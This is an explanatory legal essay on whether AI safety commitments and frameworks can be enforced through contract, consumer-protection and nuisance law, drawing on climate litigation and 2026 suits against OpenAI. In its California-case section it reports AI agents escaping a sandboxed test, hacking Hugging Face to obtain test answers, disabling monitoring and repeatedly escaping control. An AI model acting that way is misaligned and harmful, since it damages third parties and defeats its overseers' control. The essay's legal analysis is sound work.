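# Could courts enforce governments' and developers' published AI safety commitments?

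## What has been promised, and why is a public promise not binding by itself?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies or governments to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These dangers range from AI helping people build biological weapons to AI systems escaping their operators' control. The companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. Most of the companies' promises are voluntary commitments, which no statute or contract required them to make. The governments' promises mostly take the form of summit declarations, which lawyers class as soft law because the states that endorse them accept no legal obligation.

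On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued five developers in San Francisco over these dangers. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The groups allege, among other things, that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). California has sued OpenAI separately. What such suits can achieve depends in part on what the developers promised and how the law treats a promise to the public.

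### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. The companies promised to test models before release by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

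The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is more specific about some commitments than others. The companies accept fairly concrete duties on model weights, such as limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, but they only "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. This July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer whose new model merely matched its rivals' could argue that it had promised nothing about that model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), written for the September group of companies, instead uses each company's own most advanced model as the yardstick. In both versions, the companies say they intend to keep the commitments in place until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Fortune (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified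 who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The second large set of promises came in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which is more demanding than its American predecessor. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated and explaining how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could keep risks below the thresholds, the companies committed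 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gave this pledge the most prominence, which was justified because the pledge could halt a company's main business if a court could enforce it.

### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will apply when a model has them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The typical framework consists of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes a specified step if a model proves capable of something dangerous. A lawyer can usefully divide the document into a capability threshold, a required safeguard, a decision rule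 and a right to amend.

The capability threshold is the "if". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's thresholds are more descriptive. One in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the evidence on AI risk, Google DeepMind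 attaches early-warning tests with alert thresholds to its capability levels. Developers rarely express their thresholds as numbers, and the same review contrasts them with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit quantitative risk thresholds are familiar.

The "then" part of the commitment is the required safeguard. For this weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections that include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls, continual testing and security measures against theft. It says the specifics may change but the protection will remain at least as robust.

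A decision rule makes release depend on the safeguard. OpenAI's rule is that it does not deploy a High-capability model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The rule is already relevant to a forthcoming model, Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the expert recommendation to an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, but it is often less clear who makes the final decision inside a developer. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the advisory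 group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Developers also reserve the right to amend their policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to update the policy among the features that frameworks share. Anthropic describes its policy as a "living document" and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. Anthropic also makes some promises stronger than others. It expects to carry out some plans whatever its competitors do, describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and declines to commit unilaterally to the steps it recommends for the whole industry.

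SB 53, a California statute in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so some of these commitments are no longer voluntary. But OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document to address that statute and European rules, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Much of what developers have promised is therefore still voluntary.

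### What governments promised

Governments have worded their commitments more cautiously. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding it. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue", in the words of the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 nations went a little further and agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in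 February 2025, shifted the emphasis to inclusion and sustainability, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its closing statement.

In short, the states promised to study, talk and coordinate. No government promised in these declarations to stop a dangerous model, and the promises are so general that a citizen would have trouble showing that one had been broken.

### Have the companies kept their word?

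Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator by the end of 2024, counting only the companies' own public disclosures. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

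The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible with eleven zeros and no score above two thirds. Scores were highest for marking AI-generated content, at 92.2%, but companies that make no images or sound passed automatically.

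These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of what they did, so a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. A judge would be more interested in how often the two scorers initially agreed on whether a company had done what it said, which was 75.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments, and opposing lawyers in a lawsuit would be unlikely to agree more often.

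There is even less evidence about the newer promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardized external audits exist. The report predicts that adherence will vary between companies and domains, citing a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study of this kind in which performance was best on marking content and worst on securing model weights. This matches the results of Wang and colleagues, so the two sources should probably count as one piece of evidence.

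Some developers have also missed specific commitments. Four agreed at Bletchley to open their models to government testing before release. Five months later, three of them had yet to give the British testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy change log that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months in the next version of the policy. The lapse was trivial, but it shows that a developer that misses its own deadline can also change it.

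### Why a public promise is not a contract

Courts in the English and American tradition enforce bargains, in which each side gives something in return for what the other gives, rather than promises as such. Lawyers call what each side gives "consideration", and without it even a solemn public promise normally has no legal force.

A promise to the public can still become a contract. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler as directed. Louisa Carlill bought one, used it, fell ill and sued, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. The advertisement specified what a member of the public had to do and what she would get, and it cited a £1,000 bank deposit as proof that the company was serious. AI safety commitments have none of these features.

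The first thing missing from the White House commitments is a bargain, since the administration gave up nothing in exchange for them. The text contains no payment, license or immunity for the companies. Nor did the administration promise them freedom from regulation, which one could argue they were buying. It announced in the same document that it would keep taking executive action and pursue legislation, and it called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

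The commitments also lack an identified promisee, a person to whom the developer owes performance. A commitment to prevent catastrophes benefits everyone without singling anyone out. If the federal government were the promisee, it would hold the claim. An outsider can enforce other people's contract only if the parties meant to give outsiders that right, and nothing in the White House or Seoul texts suggests that they did.

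Reserving the right to change course further weakens a promise. Lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the promisor free to do as it likes. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve", although they also undertook to explain any change publicly, with reasons. On a strict reading, that duty to explain is one of the firmest things they agreed to. Even if a developer later amends its framework, the version in force on the day of a release remains a record of what it told the public that day, which matters a great deal for the other ways of using the framework in court.

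American courts will, however, sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain if the promisor should have expected somebody to rely on it, somebody did, and only enforcement would prevent injustice. This doctrine, promissory estoppel, might help a business that chose a supplier because of its safety framework. It does little for a bystander, who has usually never read the framework and changed nothing because of it. A developer can also write its framework into a contract with a customer, which gives that customer an ordinary contractual claim. Continental European courts don't require consideration, but they still ask whether the promisor meant to be legally bound, and a document that describes its own contents as "voluntary commitments" is poor evidence of that. The status of the summit declarations also depends on intention, and states that mean to bind themselves conclude treaties.

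### What a court can do with a promise

A promise that is not a contract can still matter in court. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological capabilities until certain filters are in place, then releases one without them.

A court that *enforced the promise* would order the company to install the filters or withdraw the model. To do so, it would need a source of obligation besides the promise itself, such as a contract or a statute that requires developers to follow what they publish.

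A court could also *punish a false statement*. The law on misleading claims covers statements likely to deceive their audience about something that matters to the audience's decisions. It requires a company's words to match the facts, but it does not require anyone to have a safety framework. The developer can therefore comply by installing the filters or by withdrawing the statement, and the public is safer only if it installs the filters.

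Or a court could *use the promise as evidence of reasonable care*. If the model helps someone cause an injury, the victim may sue for negligence. The developer's legal obligation is then the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others and would apply even if the developer had published no commitments. The framework is evidence that the company foresaw this danger and thought filters were a sensible precaution. A jury may consider this when deciding the standard of care, the level of precaution that was reasonable in the circumstances.

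Whichever of these a plaintiff attempts, the suit needs the same five elements.

- **A legal claim.** Some rule of law must forbid what the defendant did. The groups in the San Francisco suit invoke the UCL.
- **A plaintiff with standing.** The person suing must show a sufficient connection to the harm, which is hard when the harm is a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally and has not happened.
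- **A breach.** The plaintiff must prove that the defendant fell short of what the rule demanded. Vague wording and secret test results both get in the way.
- **A causal link.** The breach must have caused the harm or, in a suit about the future, be likely to cause it.
- **An available remedy.** The court must have the power to order something useful, such as damages or an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

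### The climate precedent

Climate campaigners have already worked through this list, with emissions pledges instead of safety frameworks. Setzer and Higham's 2026 annual survey for the London School of Economics counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, including 249 filed in 2025. The total includes complaints to regulators and suits brought to obstruct climate policy, so far fewer cases resemble the AI suits. Those that do rest on three main theories. Some plaintiffs argue that a large emitter breaches its duty of care. At least 25 cases filed since 2015 have sought to change a company's high-emitting business as a whole, but none has yet resulted in an order to do so that remains in force. Other plaintiffs rely on human rights law and a state's positive obligation to protect people from harm. Many of the challenges to governments' overall climate policies, of which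 there are at least 163, use this argument. Of the 49 such challenges that have reached a country's highest court, 18 ended well for climate action and 31 badly. Others claim that a company or government has misled people about its climate record or plans. Setzer and Higham count at least 226 of these climate-washing cases, and claimants have won more than 65% of those decided. Plaintiffs have thus done best when challenging what a defendant said about its conduct, and worst when asking a court to change how a company does business.

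## When is a safety promise a misleading claim?

Consumer protection law concerns the impression a company's words leave on readers. How hard it is to prove that a developer misled people about its precautions depends on who the readers are and how much vagueness a court will excuse. American and European judges treat vagueness quite differently.

### The tests for deception

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can enforce it. Under a 1983 policy statement that it still applies, the FTC must show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not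 have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was misled.

Two details of the 1983 statement matter for AI. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the company made it expressly or if it concerns health or safety, so a developer could not easily argue that a specific safety claim was immaterial. When a company addresses a specialized audience, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim. The FTC's example is a drug advertisement aimed at doctors.

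California's UCL is broader, and its three branches work independently. Under the *unlawful* branch, a business practice that violates almost any other statute also violates the UCL. The *unfair* branch can reach practices that no other law forbids. California courts have never settled on one test for unfairness. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy that the legislature has already declared. The *fraudulent* branch covers practices likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, need not prove that the business knew its practice was deceptive, that any customer was deceived or that anyone lost money. Even a literally true statement can violate this branch if it leaves a false impression.

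The European Union's main rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into their national laws. A trader breaks it by giving false information, or by presenting true information deceptively, if this is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. This consumer is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The European test is narrower than the Californian one because it requires a transactional decision, and a bystander who fears a dangerous model but never considers buying access to it does not make one.

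Under the directive, a trader also misleads consumers if it breaks a code of conduct it has undertaken to follow, provided that it advertises its adherence and that the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The directive defines a code as rules that no law imposes and that traders in a given sector undertake to follow, and the promises that 16 developers made in Seoul arguably fit. The promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks exceed the threshold is firm enough, but it is doubtful that an outsider can verify it, because each company sets its own threshold and runs most of the tests. This provision, too, requires a link to the consumer's transactional decision.

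### Puffery, facts and promises about the future

American courts do not punish puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan on its own was an opinion that nobody could prove or disprove. The slogan became misleading when Papa John's ran it beside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the comparisons influenced buyers. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is also puffery, but if the company prints it above a list of specific safeguards, a court may read the two together.

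Statements of present fact are the easiest to challenge as misleading. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-conferencing company Zoom of having told users for years that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption, under which only the participants hold the keys. The agency said Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to meetings. Zoom's claim described a technical arrangement, so it could be checked against the actual system without debating what "secure" means. Zoom settled the case. An AI developer makes the same type of claim when it says it screens all requests to a model or tests models in an isolated environment.

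A company may make a promise honestly and later fail to keep it, so breaking a promise does not by itself show that it was misleading. But a promise also implies that the speaker currently intends to keep it and has some reason to think it can. An English judge remarked in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, and both American and English law have since treated a promise made without intending to keep it as a misrepresentation. The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For a safety framework, relevant evidence would include whether the company had budgeted for the promised safeguard, assigned staff to it, or already decided to release the model regardless.

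A safety framework stays on the company's website for months or years. A developer that abandons a practice but leaves the description online is making a false statement about the present, even if the description was sincere when published. This is probably the most useful point in the doctrine for a regulator, because the regulator need not prove what executives intended when they wrote the policy. The developer's best protection is to amend the document before changing the practice.

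### What climate plaintiffs have won

Courts have applied these distinctions to emissions promises in climate-washing cases. In March 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 19 statements by the airline KLM and found 15 of them misleading. The campaign group Fossielvrij had challenged KLM's "Fly Responsibly" advertisements and a scheme that invited passengers to pay toward reforestation or cleaner fuel. The court found that some statements suggested an environmental benefit without specifying it, while others overstated the benefits of measures that only marginally reduced the damage flying does. KLM had already stopped using the advertisements, and the court ordered no correction. The airline may still advertise flights without warning passengers that flying is unsustainable, but any statements it makes about its climate ambitions must be honest and concrete.

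In October 2025, a Paris court ruled against the oil company TotalEnergies in a case brought by three environmental groups. They had sued over its stated ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and its claim to be a major player in the energy transition. Although these were rather loose promises about the future, the judges found them misleading because consumers would think that buying the company's energy supported a transition in line with the Paris climate agreement, while TotalEnergies was continuing to expand oil and gas production. The court gave the company a month to remove the statements, required it to link to the judgment from its website, and awarded each group €8,000. It rejected the complaints about the company's publicity for natural gas and biofuels, although the subjects were closely related, because that material was not promoting energy to consumers.

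In February 2026, Australia's Federal Court dismissed a suit against the gas producer Santos over its description of natural gas as clean energy and its plan to reach net zero emissions by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group, had sued in 2021. On paper, Australian law favors such suits, because a statement about the future counts as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for it, and the company must produce evidence of them. But Santos had published its plan in documents written mainly for investors, and Australian courts consider how the intended audience would read a statement. Investors know that a target for 2040 depends on technology and prices, which a household choosing an electricity supplier may not know.

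American defendants argue that their words were too general to mislead anyone, but the Amsterdam court ruled against KLM partly because its claims were so general that a consumer could not tell what lay behind them. A developer that advertised its chatbot to European consumers as "developed responsibly" would be open to the same criticism. However, European judges reading environmental claims could draw on years of official guidance about what such claims must contain, and since September 2026 an amendment to the directive has required a detailed, independently checked plan behind any claim about future environmental performance. AI safety claims have no equivalent, so a court would have to decide for itself how much detail they must give the average consumer.

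Climate plaintiffs could also check TotalEnergies' claims against its production and scientists' estimates of how fast emissions must fall, both of which were public. By contrast, a plaintiff who wants to show that an AI developer's safeguards are weaker than its statements suggest will usually need the developer's own test results.

### Could the FTC enforce the 2023 commitments?

Some American lawyers argued from the start that the FTC could enforce the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 under section 5, without any new law. The companies had announced the commitments to the public, so a company that broke one would, they reasoned, be deceiving its customers.

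The history of online privacy supports this. In the late 1990s no general American statute required a website to have a privacy policy. Many published one anyway, and in 1998 the FTC accused the web-hosting service GeoCities of passing on personal information that it had promised to keep to itself. The agency has brought many such cases since. It has also enforced codes that companies joined by choice. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and one of the charges was that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. (The size of the payment reflected an earlier settlement that Google had violated.)

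A legal route therefore exists, but the text of the commitments is a bigger obstacle. A promise to advance research on societal risks is too vague for the FTC to check against the facts. Promises to limit access to model weights and to test models before release are easier to check, since the agency can demand internal documents and find out whether the company did these things. The FTC would then have to show that the promise reached consumers and influenced their choices. Showing that it reached them is easiest if the company repeated it on its own website or in sales material. A business customer worried about stolen weights could plausibly have cared about such a promise, but most people who use a chatbot to write e-mails have never heard of the commitments.

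The remaining obstacle is political, because nobody can make the FTC bring a case and its willingness to bring AI cases has varied with the administration. In December 2025 it withdrew its year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI innovation. State attorneys general, who have their own consumer protection laws, have been far more active.

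### California's case against OpenAI

The best test so far of this theory is *People v. OpenAI*, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. It arose from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. AI agents running on those models escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and reported that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own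 research infrastructure, so the main facts of the attack are not in dispute. The parties will dispute what OpenAI had told the public beforehand and whether it was true.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and research environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage. He says OpenAI also assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But he also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting, that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it learned of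 the attack days later from Hugging Face.

Some of these alleged assurances are more useful to the state than others. "Appropriate safeguards" is close to puffery, and OpenAI can say that it considered its safeguards appropriate at the time. "Constant oversight" is more useful because it describes a practice that either existed or did not. If OpenAI used those words, its failure to notice a two-and-a-half-day attack is strong evidence that the statement was false. If it said something looser, such as that it monitors its models closely, the same failure is weaker evidence. Bonta is paraphrasing in these passages, so much will depend on the exact wording, date and place of each statement.

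California's case uses OpenAI's published policies as evidence of what the company knew and claimed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the filing, identifies one of these policies as OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and the alleged failure as a lack of the continuous monitoring it called for. If the summary is right, California is using the framework much as the FTC used privacy policies, as a published description of precautions that were allegedly not in place.

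The allegation about incident numbers depends on what OpenAI did not disclose. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Silence alone is rarely deceptive, but a company that discloses some incidents can mislead people who assume it has disclosed them all. So the state will have to show that OpenAI presented its public list as reasonably complete, and that both figures count the same kind of event over the same period. A brief, harmless escape may count as a loss of control in a subpoena response but not belong on a public list of serious incidents.

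Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on September 30 and complains of receiving "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The alleged obstruction is less relevant to whether OpenAI deceived anyone than to whether the state can get evidence, since many of the facts that would prove or disprove its case are in OpenAI's files.

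California is suing under the UCL and for public nuisance. Under the UCL's fraudulent branch, the state has to show only that the assurances were likely to deceive. The unfair branch gives it a fallback, because a judge could find it unfair to run tests that endanger strangers even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. Public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, does not depend on any statement either. California wants orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, plus penalties, restitution and any profits from the violations.

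OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The first point is a weak defense against the deception claim, because if all developers struggle to control their agents, it is less plausible that any of them could truthfully promise strict control. The same point may be a stronger defense against the unfairness and nuisance claims, where a judge will want to know what a reasonable developer would have done.

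The state's own filing offers OpenAI a stronger defense. Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites its reports this fall that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta uses these warnings as proof that OpenAI knew the danger, but OpenAI can cite them to show that it hid nothing, and argue that no reasonable reader of its publications would have believed its containment was perfect. This defense has limits. Warnings published after July cannot help with statements made before then, and a general warning does not cure a specific falsehood. For example, a company that warns that sandboxes sometimes fail still misleads people if it falsely adds that someone always monitors them.

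No court has ruled on any of this. In a November 22 newsletter, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026). California gives a defendant 30 days from service to respond, so even a decision on whether the claims are legally sufficient is unlikely before 2027.

Four advocacy groups had filed a private suit in the same court four days earlier, using the same statute but nearly the opposite argument. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups quote the developers' warnings at length, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", and add that the companies "are not wrong". Their case relies on the industry's alarming statements being true, whereas California has to show that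 OpenAI's reassurances were false. The two positions are compatible, and a developer would find it awkward to answer both, because the more it stresses its warnings to show that it misled nobody, the more it supports the claim that its business is dangerous.

### Florida's earlier suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first state-led suit of its kind. He accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint brings ten counts against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and child-friendly while knowing it was unsafe, and he links the product to suicides, mass shootings, fraud and cognitive decline among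 minors, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Florida is asking a court to make OpenAI comply with the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, and find that the company breached its duty of care to consumers, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports OpenAI's response that it had put in place "industry leading protections" for minors, including age prediction and parental controls. Florida argues that these controls are inadequate.

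Florida has the more conventional consumer-law case. Consumers use ChatGPT, and a claim that it is safe for a 12-year-old bears directly on parents' decisions about whether to let their children use it. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of users in the state are under 13. California's case concerns statements about internal research, which consumers neither see nor buy. A win for Florida would confirm that consumer law covers ordinary product-safety marketing even when the product is a chatbot, but it would take a win for California to show that the same law covers what developers say about containing their most dangerous experiments.

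Florida makes minor use of OpenAI's published policies to argue that a Florida court has power over the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. It describes the foundation as responsible for the company's safety mission and for publishing the "Model Specifications", which set out how the models should behave. Publishing a policy can therefore have another legal consequence, because the organization that signs it may find it harder to say that a subsidiary was responsible.

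By November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children or bad advice to adults, Boone reports. After the Hugging Face attack, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, including Uthmeier, wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. All 15 are Republicans, whereas Bonta is a Democrat. The letter concerns OpenAI's conduct and identifies no misleading statement, so a state that sued on that basis would have to rely on the ban on unfair practices or search OpenAI's publications for a false statement, as Bonta has done.

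### Three commitments under the test

Suppose a regulator examined three commitments from frameworks in force in 2026, each of which the developer had also mentioned in its sales material.

Anthropic says its protections against weapons misuse may change but will remain at least as robust. This assurance is vague because "robust" has no unit, and an American court would be inclined to call it an opinion. It could still be challenged because it makes a comparison. If Anthropic replaced one filter with another, and its own tests showed that the new filter let through several times as many dangerous requests, the regulator could use those figures to show that the company did not believe its own assurance. Without such figures, the regulator's case would fail. A European court might instead ask whether an ordinary customer could tell from the sentence what protection existed, and it could decide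 against the company.

OpenAI says it does not deploy a High-capability model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. To show that this was misleading, a regulator would first have to show that the model had High capability, which OpenAI itself decides. Whether the risks were "sufficiently" minimized is a matter of judgment, and a court would be reluctant to replace the company's judgment with its own. But the statement also implies that somebody assessed the risks and honestly reached a conclusion. If the company released the model before finishing the assessment, or after its Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards inadequate, the statement would have misled people about the process. The regulator should therefore focus on whether the assessment was missing or dishonest rather than on how much risk remained.

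The most precise commitment is Anthropic's plan to maintain screening classifiers on models that reach its weapons threshold, because classifiers are either running or not. If Anthropic switched them off for paying customers and left the policy online, the regulator would have a false statement of present fact, as in the Zoom case. The dispute would probably be about scope, since a reader may assume that the protection covers every use of the model, while the company may have meant only the version it sells. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers that it uses in its products, so a promise limited to products would have remained true even during the attack.

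Under this test, the commitments that are easiest to enforce are often the least ambitious. A developer can keep its promise about classifiers and still release a dangerous model. A claim that risks are "sufficiently minimized" addresses the danger itself, but it is much harder to prove false.

### Do frameworks address consumers at all?

Developers can object that a safety framework is a technical policy they write for regulators, researchers and one another, not an advertisement. Few customers have read it. Those who haven't were not deceived by it, and those who have probably chose the chatbot for its price or how well it writes. Developers can also argue that the First Amendment gives wide protection to contributions to public debate, though none to misleading commercial speech, and a paper about the risks of AI looks more like a contribution to public debate.

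California's courts faced a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike*. Nike had answered criticism of its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. An activist, Marc Kasky, sued under the UCL, alleging that Nike's statements about pay and conditions were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. The majority treated the statements as commercial speech because a company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included actual and potential buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it, and the parties settled. *Kasky* therefore remains good law in California. The majority's reasoning applies well to a developer's account of how it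 tests and monitors its models, but not to its predictions about the future of humanity.

A legal claim can still succeed when the audience is expert, as the FTC's example of the drug advertisement shows. Large companies and public agencies buy access to AI models, and their security staff read technical documents before signing. These readers take a more specific meaning from a sentence about monitoring than the general public would, so the sentence is more capable of being false. But experts also notice qualifications such as "may evolve" or "sufficiently", and will give the promise less weight. Any plaintiff relying on an investor-facing plan like Santos's has to overcome this difficulty.

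The objection is strongest in Europe, where the consumer's transactional decision is part of the test and the Paris court let TotalEnergies keep publicity that was not selling energy. A regulator there would have a better case if it relied on places where the developer repeats the framework to customers, such as product pages, launch announcements and app-store descriptions, rather than on the framework itself. California's attorney general has more freedom to act, because the law there covers statements likely to deceive the public and does not require a sale. Even so, Bonta's lawyers would be wise to show that businesses relying on OpenAI's products cared how it ran its tests, because a judge might accept that OpenAI's assurances were false but doubt that they could have changed anyone's decision.

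## Can investors, donors or charity regulators enforce safety statements?

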